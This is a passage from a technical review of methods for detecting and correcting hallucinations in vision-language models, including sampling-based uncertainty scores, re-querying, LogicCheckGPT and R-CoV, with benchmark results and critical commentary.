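These figures are detection accuracy, the share of answers the method correctly labels as hallucinated or not, which can make a weak detector look good. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, a detector that never gives a warning is right 90% of the time. VL-Uncertainty's 92% with InternVL2-26B on ScienceQA is therefore hard to interpret, especially as plain semantic entropy reached 91.3%.

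The method also depends heavily on its settings, as further tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 218 questions of MM-Vet show:

| Version | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change to image or question | 72.5% |
| Blur only | 77.1% |
| Rewording only | 74.3% |
| Both, as in the main experiments | 82.1% |
| Both, with a narrower range of blur | 74.3% |
| Both, with a larger rewording model | 73.4% |
| Rewording plus cropping instead of blur | 67.4% |

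The full method gains about 21 questions over the unchanged input. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter rewording model with a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family removes nearly all of that gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to larger models' tendency to add unnecessary details to the question. However, the main results use the best-performing settings, which were chosen on the same MM-Vet questions, so part of the advantage on MM-Vet may come from that choice.

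Cropping did worse than leaving the image unchanged, which makes sense because a crop can cut out what the question is about. Blurring has a similar weakness when the question is about small print or a distant sign. A model that reads a licence plate correctly may fail on the blurred copies, and the method will then flag a correct answer.

### Comparing clean and distorted images

VL-Uncertainty combines the answers to all five altered inputs into one score. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), a framework for testing detection methods on questions about medical images, separates answers to clean images from answers to distorted ones. It generates one answer at low temperature, then n answers to the clean image and n to distorted copies at a temperature of 1. The distortions are small rotations and shifts, changes in brightness and colour, and added noise. *HEDGE* then computes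 three scores.

RadFlag is the share of clean-image samples whose meaning differs from that of the low-temperature answer. If that answer is "bus" and four of the ten samples name another vehicle, the score is 0.4. This requires only text and no distorted images. The second score is semantic entropy on the clean-image answers. The third, VASE (vision-amplified semantic entropy), brings in the distorted copies:

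VASE = H(softmax(s_clean + (s_clean − s_distorted)))

The two s terms list each group's share of the answers, and softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities. In the bus example, the clean shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the distorted copies produce the same shares, VASE is about 1.08. If their shares are instead 0.3 for "bus", 0.5 for "truck" and 0.2 for "van", VASE falls to about 1.01. It falls even though the answers changed, because the formula adds weight to an answer that loses support when the image gets worse. VAP uses a similar idea, that text which survives heavy distortion probably comes from the language prior. Under VL-Uncertainty, the same shift towards "truck" would count as a warning, so researchers evidently don't agree on what a change under distortion means.

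HEDGE's versions of semantic entropy and VASE weight the answers by token probability, so they need grey-box access. A user who has only the text output could instead use the frequency of each group of answers, as Farquhar and colleagues did, but Gautam and colleagues didn't test that for VASE.

They tested LLaVA-Med, Med-Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 451 radiology questions from VQA-RAD and 500 endoscopy questions from KvasirVQA-x1. A language model compared each answer with the reference answer and decided whether it was a hallucination. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL on the radiology questions, with a prompt that asks for a concise answer and a grouping step that checks whether answers imply each other:

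| Samples per condition | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With one sample, semantic entropy can't do better than chance, because a single answer always forms a single group. All three scores barely improve after about ten samples. The text-only score is as good as the other two here, and at ten samples it needs 11 answers, while VASE needs 21. On the endoscopy images, VASE scored slightly higher, at 0.891, compared with 0.876 for semantic entropy and 0.853 for RadFlag in its best configuration.

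How well disagreement between samples detected hallucinations depended more on the model than on the choice of score. On the endoscopy questions, Qwen2.5-VL often reached an AUROC of 0.85 or more, while Med-Gemma frequently stayed between 0.52 and 0.60, which is close to guessing. A user therefore can't assume that a published AUROC carries over to the model behind a different service. Detection also depended on the wording of the prompt. It was hardest when the prompt demanded a single full sentence, and usually easier when the prompt simply asked for a concise answer.

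### Keeping the tests separate

Some answers stay the same however the question is worded but change when the image is altered, while others change with the wording but not with the image. A single score doesn't distinguish these cases, so Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *UHP Detection*, test the effects of rewording and image changes separately. They also test logical consistency by turning a yes-or-no question into a statement and its negation, such as "There is a chair in the image" and "There is no chair in the image", and checking whether the model contradicts itself by accepting both.

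The VLM judges each statement repeatedly, first with one fixed wording and several altered images, then with the original image and several wordings. This gives four groups of true-or-false answers. For each group, a program calculates how often the answers match the original answer and how often they match one another. It also calculates how much the groups differ, which brings the total to 14 numbers. A small classifier then learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers are associated with hallucinations.

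The method needs no access to the model beyond its text output, but it requires labelled examples and handles only yes-or-no questions. Ezzati and colleagues tested it on InstructBLIP-7B, InternVL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL. Its AUROC was higher than that of the strongest earlier black-box method by up to 18.7 points on the AMBER benchmark and up to 13.3 points on the PhD benchmark. Some of the gain may come from the labels, which methods such as VL-Uncertainty don't use. A user without labelled data can still ask the model about a statement and its negation and check whether the answers contradict each other.

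### A test on a current commercial model

Most tests of sampling methods still use small open models. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), for instance, compares semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and VL-Uncertainty on five models with four to eight billion parameters. An exception is *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current Google model. It uses photographs and questions from blind users, with up to 150 examples for each of three problems: a poor image, a vague or invalid question, and a clear question that the picture leaves open. A good uncertainty score is higher for these examples than for clean ones.

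| Method, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Poor image | Unclear question | Image and question don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Word overlap between answers | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy with VL-Uncertainty's sampler | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The numbers are AUROCs, and all four methods work from sampled answers alone. VL-Uncertainty barely beats chance on poor images. Plain semantic entropy does better even with the same sampler, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. It also scored much higher on poor images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 0.85 against 0.61. This may be because VL-Uncertainty's blurring and rewording create disagreement about clear photographs too, which makes them harder to tell from poor ones.

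On Gemini, simple word overlap between answers did as well as semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. When answers are short, a user could therefore start by comparing their words, without running a second model.

This part of the benchmark tests whether a method detects unclear input, not whether it detects hallucinations. A model may answer a question about a blurry photograph correctly, or invent a chair in a sharp one. To test for hallucinations directly, Wang and colleagues degraded the image or the question and checked whether the uncertainty score rose most where a correct answer became wrong. Across their experiments, changes in the score were only weakly related to these failures. They also found that some apparently good detectors may depend on the length of the answers. If a model writes longer answers about poor photographs, and long answers vary more than short ones,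 a detector can score well without measuring uncertainty about the content.

These results weaken the case for VL-Uncertainty in particular. They are mixed for semantic entropy. It clearly responds to bad input on a current model, but it is much less certain that a low score means a correct answer.

### Splitting a long caption into claims

Long descriptions can't be compared as whole answers, because two samples may differ even if every statement in both is true. One may begin with the dog and the other with the cups. The usual solution is to split the description into claims and score each separately. "A brown dog lies under a table next to a chair" contains at least four claims: there is a dog, the dog is brown, the dog lies under a table, and there is a chair next to the table. Each has to make sense alone, so the second and third must name the dog instead of using "it."

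One option is to compare each claim with complete new descriptions of the image. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes the same approach with text models, using 25 sampled responses. A language model judges whether each sample supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is the entropy over those three groups. Reusing the same 25 samples for every claim keeps the number of requests down.

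This approach has trouble with objects that image descriptions leave out. Suppose that 2 of 10 new descriptions mention a chair that isn't in the image, 3 mention a bowl that is, and the rest mention neither. The entropy is 0.50 for the chair and 0.61 for the bowl, so the bowl looks more doubtful, even though a description that omits the bowl doesn't deny that it is there. Entropy is also 0 whether all ten samples support a claim or all ten contradict it. A user should therefore count supporting and contradicting samples separately instead of relying on entropy alone.

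Farquhar and colleagues avoid the silence problem by asking questions about each claim. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. A language model then wrote questions that each claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. For each question, they calculated the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results for each claim. This version used only text output and detected false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

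Questions used to check a description of a picture can wrongly assume that an object is there. For the claim "the chair is wooden", an obvious question is "What is the chair made of?" This is the kind of loaded question HalluScope tests. If the model invented the chair but answered "wood" three times, the entropy would be 0. The claim that there is a chair therefore has to be checked first. The number of requests also grows with the number of claims. With one question per claim and three answers per question, 12 claims require 36 more requests.

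Using token probabilities takes less computation than asking for repeated answers, because the service produces them along with the caption. For *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote and hand-labelled four claims for each of 350 descriptions by LLaVA models. Of the 1,400 claims, 42.9% were false, a high share partly because the researchers kept only descriptions with at least one hallucination. They linked each claim to the passage it came from and trained small classifiers on statistics of the token probabilities in that passage. The classifiers were nearly as accurate as asking LLaVA whether each claim was correct, but needed no further answers from the VLM. This grey-box method requires access to token probabilities and labelled training data.

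### What to do with the score

Majority voting can change the answer, but the other methods in this section only attach a number to it. If a description mentions a chair that isn't in the image, giving the word "chair" an entropy of 1.5 doesn't remove the error. To reduce hallucinations, the user or a program has to act on the number, for example by deleting the claim, withholding the answer or looking for better evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response should depend on the source of the doubt, with the user taking a new photograph if the image is poor or asking a new question if the original is unclear. Altering the image and the wording in separate rounds, as Ezzati and colleagues do, may help a user to tell which is needed.

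Farquhar and colleagues measure the benefit by refusing to answer the questions with the highest entropy and calculating accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and a filter withholds 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Accuracy on the remaining 80 is 77.5%. The user sees 18 wrong answers instead of 30, but also 62 correct answers instead of 70. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and on where the user sets the threshold.

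## Can the model find its own errors when it is questioned again?

A model that has mentioned a chair in its description of an image will often answer "No" when a user then asks, "Is there a chair in the image?" The description is usually the answer that is wrong. Re-querying uses such contradictions to find errors. It can expose a hallucinated object even if the object appears in every caption, whereas majority voting and semantic entropy only help when repeated answers vary.

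### Why a short question can succeed where a caption failed

Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, give an example from LLaVA-1.5. The model described a living room with a dining table, a potted plant on the floor and a television mounted on the wall. All three statements were false, and when the researchers asked a short yes-or-no question about each, the model answered "No". They then checked 100 short questions by hand for each of two models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answers were correct this often:

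| Type of claim | "No" was correct | "Yes" was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Object existence | 94% | 97% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% |

The 100 questions were spread over three types of claim, so each percentage is based on few answers, but the gap between objects and the other two types is wide. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the answers about attributes and relations were wrong. Han and colleagues then retrain the model on these contradictions, which requires its weights, but anyone can ask the questions without them.

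Even if a model's "yes" answers are right 97% of the time, it may still miss many false objects, because most objects in a caption are real. Suppose a set of captions mentions 100 objects, 10 of them false, and the model answers "no" for 5 of the false ones and none of the real ones. It answers "yes" 95 times and is right 90 of those times, or about 95%, but it has missed half of the hallucinations.

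Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, separately about each object they had named in their descriptions. The models denied between 44% and 62% of the objects they had invented and confirmed the rest, so asking once catches about half of them. Khayatan and colleagues' figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B on direct questions about plausible but absent objects falls in the same range.

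Part of the explanation is probably that a new conversation doesn't include the caption's earlier words, so "table next to a" can no longer make "chair" likely. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the image matters at each step by comparing the next word's probabilities with and without it. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two sets became much more alike after about the first fifth of the text, and false objects were about ten times as common after that point as before it. This timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because models also tend to mention small and unclear objects late in a caption.

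The short question is also an easier task, because the model has to judge only one object and can answer "No." Captions rarely say that an object is absent, because people usually describe only what is there.

### Keeping the draft out of sight

The idea of checking an answer with new questions comes from work on text models. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrate their method with a request to name some politicians born in New York. It has four steps:

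1. The model drafts an answer. In the example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. The model reads the request and the draft, and writes questions that test the facts, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. The model answers these questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model uses the answers to write a new list, which leaves Clinton out.

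The third step is where the method can go wrong. If the draft is still in the context when the model answers the questions, the model may simply copy its earlier mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore tested three versions. In the joint version, a single prompt produces the questions and the answers with the draft in view. The two-step version answers all the questions in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft, and the factored version uses a new prompt for each question. The table shows their results with Llama 65B, an open text model:

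| Version | Precision, lists from Wikidata | Precision, lists from Wikipedia categories | F1, questions with several short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not reported |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks, but giving each question its own prompt made little further difference. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version reduced the average number of false names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

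For a picture, the equivalent is to upload the image again in a new conversation and ask about the claim without pasting in the caption. The benefit may be smaller than with text. When Wang and Lai added the caption to their yes-or-no questions, the AUROC of the model's "yes" probability fell by only 0.006 to 0.027. Still, there is little reason to include the caption, since opening a new conversation takes little effort.

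### From the object to its attributes and back

Asking a VLM directly whether an object is present is of little use if it says "yes" to almost everything, as mPLUG-Owl, an early open VLM, did on POPE. *Logical Closed Loop* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes LogicCheckGPT, which avoids yes-or-no questions. It asks the VLM to describe the object, removes the object's name from the description, and asks which things in the picture fit what is left. The VLM should name a real object again, but it often fails to name an invented one, because it took the attributes from something else in the picture or made them up.

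One of their test images shows yellow and blue umbrellas in front of a building. LLaVA-1.5's description mentioned a clock, which was there, and a person, who was not. LogicCheckGPT handled the two as follows:

1. Object extraction: GPT-3.5, a text model, listed the objects in the description, including the clock and the person.
2. Object to attributes: the VLM received the request "Could you please describe the person in the image?" and a similar one for the clock. The method asks up to three times, aiming for at least five attributes per object.
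3. Attributes to object: GPT-3.5 turned each attribute into a question that was not supposed to name the object, such as a request for all the objects in the image whose faces are not visible. The VLM answered these questions.
4. Closed-loop check: GPT-3.5 checked whether each answer mentioned the original object. The question about hidden faces produced a clock, a window and a building, but no person.
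5. Detection and correction: a program calculated how often the answers led back to the object, and GPT-3.5 rewrote the description without the person.

The number in the last step is the closed-loop rate:

S(o) = (1/n) · Σ xⱼ

Here n is the number of attribute questions about object o, and xⱼ is 1 if the answer to question j mentions the object and 0 if it doesn't. Every question about the clock led back to the clock, so its rate was 1.00. Only one of the four questions about the person did so, for a rate of 0.25. LogicCheckGPT flags an object when S(o) is below a threshold λ, which was 0.4 for LLaVA-1.5, so it kept the clock and removed the person. (Wu and colleagues state this rule the wrong way round in their introduction, where they write that the method corrects objects whose rate exceeds the threshold. Their method section and their examples use the rule given here.)

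The only question that led back to the person was about objects that "might be someone walking by the buildings", which reveals the answer. Wu and colleagues report a more serious case, in which MiniGPT-4, another early open VLM, invented trees beside a tennis court. The attributes it gave included lush green leaves and branches stretching out from trunks. A question about things with leaves and branches nearly reveals that the answer is trees, so the trees stayed in the description. The method works best for objects whose attributes many other things share, such as a red apple or a wooden chair.

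Asking the model to describe the person is a loaded question because it assumes there is one, but this method uses the details the model invents to write the next round of questions. Anyone copying the method should ask those questions in a new conversation, because otherwise the model can answer from its own earlier description instead of the image.

LogicCheckGPT asks the VLM for all the objects that are red, because "What is red in the image?" tends to produce only the most obvious one. The shorter wording gave lower accuracy. Wu and colleagues also let GPT-3.5 question the VLM freely for up to five rounds, but this did worse with most models. GPT-3.5 moved on to other objects or asked questions too simple to expose the error.

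On the adversarial split of POPE, LogicCheckGPT raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy from 50.67% to 82.00% and LLaVA-1.5's from 83.33% to 90.00%. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that the number of absent objects LLaVA-1.5 reported as present fell from 40 to 9 out of 150, while the number of present objects it missed rose from 10 to 21 out of 150.

Wu and colleagues' adaptation of SelfCheckGPT answered 88.67% of 300 questions correctly with LLaVA-1.5, four fewer than LogicCheckGPT. With mPLUG-Owl it reached 66.67%, far below LogicCheckGPT's 82.00%. If a model always says "yes", repeating the question produces the same "yes", but when asked to name everything red, the model may still leave the apple out. Indirect questions are therefore most useful with models that say "yes" too often. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Wu and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model,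 at 0.4 for two and 0.2 for the other two, and examined its effect on the POPE questions themselves.

### Asking where the object is

R-CoV, short for region-aware chain-of-verification, uses a location instead of attributes to get from the object's name to a question that leaves the name out. Xie and colleagues show how it works with a street scene that contains a car but no truck:

1. Initial response: asked "Is there a truck in the image?", LLaVA-1.5 says that there is.
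2. Entity extraction: GPT-3.5 picks out the object to check, in this case the truck.
3. Coordinates: the VLM has to give the corners of a box around the truck as four numbers between 0 and 1. It returns a box around a car in the background.
4. Region description: a program draws the box on the image as a thin red rectangle. The VLM then has to describe that region in detail, and the prompt contains the coordinates but not the word "truck". The standard version collects seven descriptions, although this example uses three.
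5. Verification: GPT-3.5 reads each description and decides whether it mentions a truck. None does.
6. Final response: GPT-3.5 corrects the original answer.

The verification score is the share of descriptions that mention the object:

V(e) = (1/L) · Σ vⱼ

Here e is the object, L is the number of descriptions, and vⱼ is 1 if description j mentions the object and 0 if it doesn't. The truck scored 0, while a handbag that was present in another picture scored 0.67. R-CoV treats an object as hallucinated if its score is below a threshold τ, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.1.

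The boxes can suggest what the model confused with the missing object. When asked to locate a nonexistent handbag, LLaVA-1.5 marked a hand, and for a nonexistent backpack it marked a skier. In another picture, it marked a bench as the chair and a painting as the potted plants. Xie and colleagues think the boxes partly explain how the hallucinations arose. This seems right for the car and the bench, since a car looks something like a truck and a bench something like a chair. But the prompt allows only four numbers as an answer, so the model has to put the box somewhere even if the word came entirely from a language prior. A box around a skier therefore doesn't show that the model mistook the skier for a backpack.

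### What R-CoV changed on POPE

R-CoV improved each of the four base models on average across the three POPE splits. Xie and colleagues report the accuracies below. The error counts are calculated from their accuracy and F1 scores and cover 450 questions about absent objects and 450 about present ones.

| Base model | Accuracy, plain → R-CoV | Absent objects reported | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
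| mPLUG-Owl | 52.56% → 87.00% | 424 → 56 | 3 → 61 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.44% → 85.89% | 131 → 30 | 63 → 97 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.00% → 91.56% | 87 → 21 | 30 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.22% → 88.00% | 4 → 14 | 120 → 94 |

POPE already consists of direct questions, so these gains show what seven region descriptions add to a plain question such as "Is there a truck?" With the first three models, R-CoV removed most of the invented objects but also some real ones. mPLUG-Owl gained 34 points because it originally said "yes" to nearly everything, which left a lot of room for improvement. Its gain is therefore weak evidence of how much the method would help a better model.

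R-CoV had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the four models. The model rarely reported absent objects on POPE, but R-CoV made it hallucinate slightly more, raising the number of these errors from 4 to 14. Accuracy improved only because the model missed 26 fewer real objects. The counts imply that R-CoV also changed some of the model's "no" answers to "yes", which makes sense if one mention in seven descriptions is enough to count an object as present.

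Detailed captions show the method's value for Qwen2.5-VL more clearly. R-CoV lowered the model's CHAIR_S from 42.0 to 30.0 and its CHAIR_I from 8.3 to 6.9, while the F1 score for the objects in the captions rose from 73.0 to 74.4. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 52.0 to 30.0 and F1 rose from 73.2 to 77.5. In a caption, R-CoV checks only the objects the model mentioned, so it can remove false objects but doesn't look for missing ones.

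These caption results don't show how much of the gain a simple question would have achieved, because Xie and colleagues didn't test a version that asks "Is there a chair?" once for each object in the caption. That version would take one VLM request per object. R-CoV takes eight, one for the coordinates and seven for the descriptions, so a caption with ten objects requires 80 further requests, plus the text processing. For everyday use, it makes sense to ask the simple question about every object first and save the region descriptions for objects whose presence matters.

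### One mention in seven

R-CoV flags an object only if none of the seven descriptions mentions it. Even a single mention makes V 1/7 (about 0.14), which is above the threshold of 0.1.

| Threshold τ | R-CoV flags an object if | POPE accuracy, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no description mentions it | 91.56% |
| 0.2 | at most one description mentions it | 88.78% |
| 0.3 | at most two descriptions mention it | 87.00% |
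| 0.4 | at most two descriptions mention it | 87.67% |

This lenient rule works because an object's absence from a description is only weak evidence that it isn't in the image. A description of the region around a real cup may mention the table and the dog instead. Suppose each description has a 40% chance of mentioning the cup, independently of the others. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.6³ ≈ 22% with three descriptions, but only 0.6⁷ ≈ 3% with seven. The reported scores for LLaVA-1.5 fit this pattern. It missed about 85 of the 450 present objects with three descriptions and 55 with seven.

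The same rule makes it easy to accept a false object. If each description has a 10% chance of repeating an invented chair, at least one of seven will do so 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52% of the time. Adding descriptions without changing the threshold makes this worse. With nine descriptions, accuracy fell to 90.67%, and false objects rose from 21 to about 34. A stricter rule is better for someone who cares more about invented objects than missed ones. At a threshold of 0.3, LLaVA-1.5 reported only about 12 absent objects, though it missed about 105 present ones.

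The last two rows of the table give an idea of the noise in these experiments. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 amount to the same rule, yet the accuracies differ by 0.67 points, or six questions out of 900, probably because the VLM wrote different descriptions in the two runs. Xie and colleagues also compared colours for the box and found 91.56% for red, 90.67% for white, 90.22% for green and 90.11% for blue. Gaps of about a point may also be due to chance, especially as they chose their settings on the same benchmark.

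The way the region was shown to the model affected accuracy too much to dismiss as noise. Accuracy was 91.56% with the box drawn on the whole image, 89.67% with the original image and the coordinates given only as text, and 83.89% with a crop of the box. The crop result was lower than the 87.00% that LLaVA-1.5 achieved with no check. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the loss of context. Inaccurate boxes may also have contributed, because a box that misses half of a cup leaves the whole cup visible when drawn on the full image, while a crop cuts part of it off. Marking the region on the full image is therefore the better way to check it.

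Another experiment replaced the model's boxes for real objects with the correct boxes from the COCO labels. CHAIR_S fell from 30.0 to 24.0, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that better localisation would help. That is doubtful, because CHAIR_S depends only on invented objects, and the procedure for checking those didn't change. If better boxes had helped the model keep more real objects, F1 should have risen, but it fell from 77.5 to 76.7. Random variation between runs seems a more likely explanation.

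### Does the check need a second model?

Both LogicCheckGPT and R-CoV use GPT-3.5 for the steps that involve only text. It never sees the image, so it can't correct the VLM's perception, but it does extract the objects, compare the answers and rewrite the result. Xie and colleagues tested what happens when LLaVA-1.5 has to do all of this itself:

| Method | POPE accuracy with GPT-3.5 | POPE accuracy with LLaVA-1.5 alone |
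|---|---|---|
| No check | not applicable | 87.00% |
| LogicCheckGPT | 91.00% | 83.33% |
| R-CoV | 91.56% | 89.89% |

Without help, LogicCheckGPT did worse than no check at all. It needs the text model to split descriptions into attributes and turn each one into a question that doesn't reveal the object, whereas R-CoV needs it only to list objects and judge whether a description mentions one of them. Even so, most of R-CoV's failures came from extracting the objects and comparing the answers.

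The helper can be an open text model. When Wu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-13B, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial split fell from 90.00% to 87.33%, still above the 83.33% it scored without a check. LLaVA-1.5-7B is weak by current standards. A current commercial VLM would probably manage the text steps without a helper, but neither paper tested one. A user can check this by reading a few dozen of the VLM's extracted lists and generated questions, where mistakes are easy to spot.

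### Asking for a single word

Liu and colleagues remove more context than the other methods do. To check a chair mentioned in a description, their language-prior-free verification sends the model the image with an instruction that names no particular object, "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase", and reads the probability that the model would answer "chair". The prompt leaves out the original description, so this probability can't depend on the words that led up to "chair" there.

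For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this probability distinguished real from false objects with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the probability of the same words inside the caption. Liu and colleagues use the score in two ways. In the first, they generate ten captions and keep the one whose objects have the highest average score. In the second, they generate three captions, delete every sentence with an object that scores 0.01 or less, and have the model combine the remaining sentences into a new caption.

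| Model and method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain | 50.0 | 15.4 | 75.1 |
| Best of ten captions | 28.8 | 7.3 | 76.7 |
| Three filtered and combined | 22.8 | 5.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain | 35.6 | 9.9 | 74.4 |
| Best of ten captions | 16.6 | 4.1 | 72.7 |
| Three filtered and combined | 8.4 | 3.1 | 70.6 |

These are large reductions, though Qwen2.5-VL's captions also lost enough real objects to lower the F1 score. The score used for filtering probably depends on how prominent an object is as well as whether it exists. Asked for one word about the photograph of the dog, a model is far more likely to answer "dog" than "bowl", so a real bowl can score almost as low as an invented chair. Filtering also removed real objects from LLaVA-1.5's captions. Combining three captions without a filter gave a CHAIR_S of 49.6 and a recall of 77.8%, while filtering at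 0.01 lowered them to 22.8 and 66.7%.

The method requires grey-box access because it uses the probability of a word the model will probably not write. A service that returns only the few most likely first tokens may not include "chair" or "bowl". Someone with black-box access could send the one-word prompt many times and count the answers, but this is impractical for probabilities near the 0.01 threshold. A word with a probability of 0.01 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 answers.

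Asking a plain question, such as "Is there a chair in this image?", seems to be a better use of token probabilities. In Wang and Lai's experiments, the probability of "yes" separated real from false objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. The comparison with 0.85 is rough because the two papers used different captions. Even if a service returns only a few candidates per token, "yes" and "no" will probably be among them, and one request per object is enough.

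The right cut-off for that probability depends on the model. To reject the most doubtful 35% of objects, Wang and Lai needed a cut-off of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. At those cut-offs, a "yes" with a probability of 0.99 would be accepted from the first model and rejected from the second. The user of a text-only service would see the same word in both cases. Wang and Lai therefore rank the objects from many images and reject a fixed share. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, rejecting about 20% on this score alone reduced the false objects in 500 descriptions from 431 to 210, but also lost 76 of the 1,232 real ones. In the experiment, the model went back and continued without the rejected object, which an ordinary API doesn't allow, but a user can apply the same ranking to a finished caption.

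### Writing the corrected answer

A correct check can still lead to a bad correction. When mPLUG-Owl was given an image of a motorcycle beside a brick wall, it described several people and two handbags that were not there. LogicCheckGPT detected both errors, and the corrected description states that there are no people and no handbags. This is true, but if the check had been wrong, the edit would have turned a true statement about a handbag into a false one, whereas deleting the statement would only have left the handbag out. Negations can also distort the measurement, since the official CHAIR program counts the dog in "no dog" as a mention of a dog, as Wang and Lai point out.

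They also note that chain-of-verification, LogicCheckGPT, R-CoV and the method of Liu and colleagues don't verify that the new text is consistent with the result of the check. In their own experiments, which banned rejected words during generation, LLaVA-1.5 wrote "bowel" when "bowl" was banned. A text model that edits a finished caption is less likely to do this, but it can miss a later mention of the object or keep the object under another name. To catch these errors, a system can extract the objects from the corrected text and compare them with the list of rejected ones, without checking the image again.

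## When does the model repeat its own mistake?

Sampling and re-querying can catch a mistake only if the check does not repeat it. If a model mistakes the shadow of a table leg for part of a chair, ten captions of the photograph may all mention a chair, and the model may answer "Yes" when asked "Is there a chair?" Both checks would then miss the mistake, which is called a shared error.

### What shared errors cost

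Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about one particular image wrongly with probability 0.7. A user who asks eleven times and takes the majority gets a wrong result whenever six or more answers are wrong:

P(wrong majority) = Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92

On an image where the model errs with probability 0.3, the same vote is wrong only about 8% of the time.

The user can't tell from average accuracy which case applies. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. Model A has a 30% chance of error on every image, so a majority vote over eleven answers cuts its error rate from 30% to 8%. Model B always fails on the same 30% of images and always succeeds on the rest, so its error rate stays at 30% however often the user asks.

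The same problem affects re-querying. Suppose a set of descriptions mentions 100 objects, of which 20 are hallucinated, and the check wrongly rejects 10% of the real ones. The result depends on how many of the false objects it catches:

| False objects caught | False objects left | Real objects left | Hallucinated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 70% | 6 | 72 | 7.7% |
| 30% | 14 | 72 | 16.3% |

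At 30%, the user loses eight real objects to remove six false ones. At the 44% to 62% that Wang and Lai measured, with the other numbers unchanged, the hallucinated share would be about 9.5% to 13.5%.

A check's score on an ordinary benchmark can therefore overstate how well it catches the model's own hallucinations. A model that correctly denies the presence of 95% of randomly chosen absent objects may still confirm half of the objects it hallucinated, because those are the plausible ones.

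### Wrong answers that don't change

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that text models repeat across samples. They collected one answer to each question at a temperature of 0 and 15 more at 0.5, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than small ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Comparing samples therefore misses a larger share of a big model's errors.

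Semantic entropy distinguished errors that varied across repeated answers from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, close to chance or worse. It can fall below chance because correct answers sometimes vary, while these errors don't. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability of "True" as the score, gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on the same errors. A direct question can therefore provide some information about errors that repeated answers don't reveal, at least for a user with grey-box access.

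The clearest cases with images are pictures that break a familiar pattern. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures to give an Adidas logo a fourth stripe or a puma a fifth leg, then asked five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count. The models made no mistakes on the unedited pictures, but their accuracy was 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. Across all the tests, which also included optical illusions and grids with one odd cell, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers followed the familiar pattern.

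Vo and colleagues also ran the tests five times with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On average, 92.8% of the answers to a question agreed with the most frequent one, yet only 17.9% of all answers were correct. At least one of the five answers was correct for 26.6% of the questions, so no method that picks one of those five can exceed that accuracy. The models' self-reported confidence averaged 91%.

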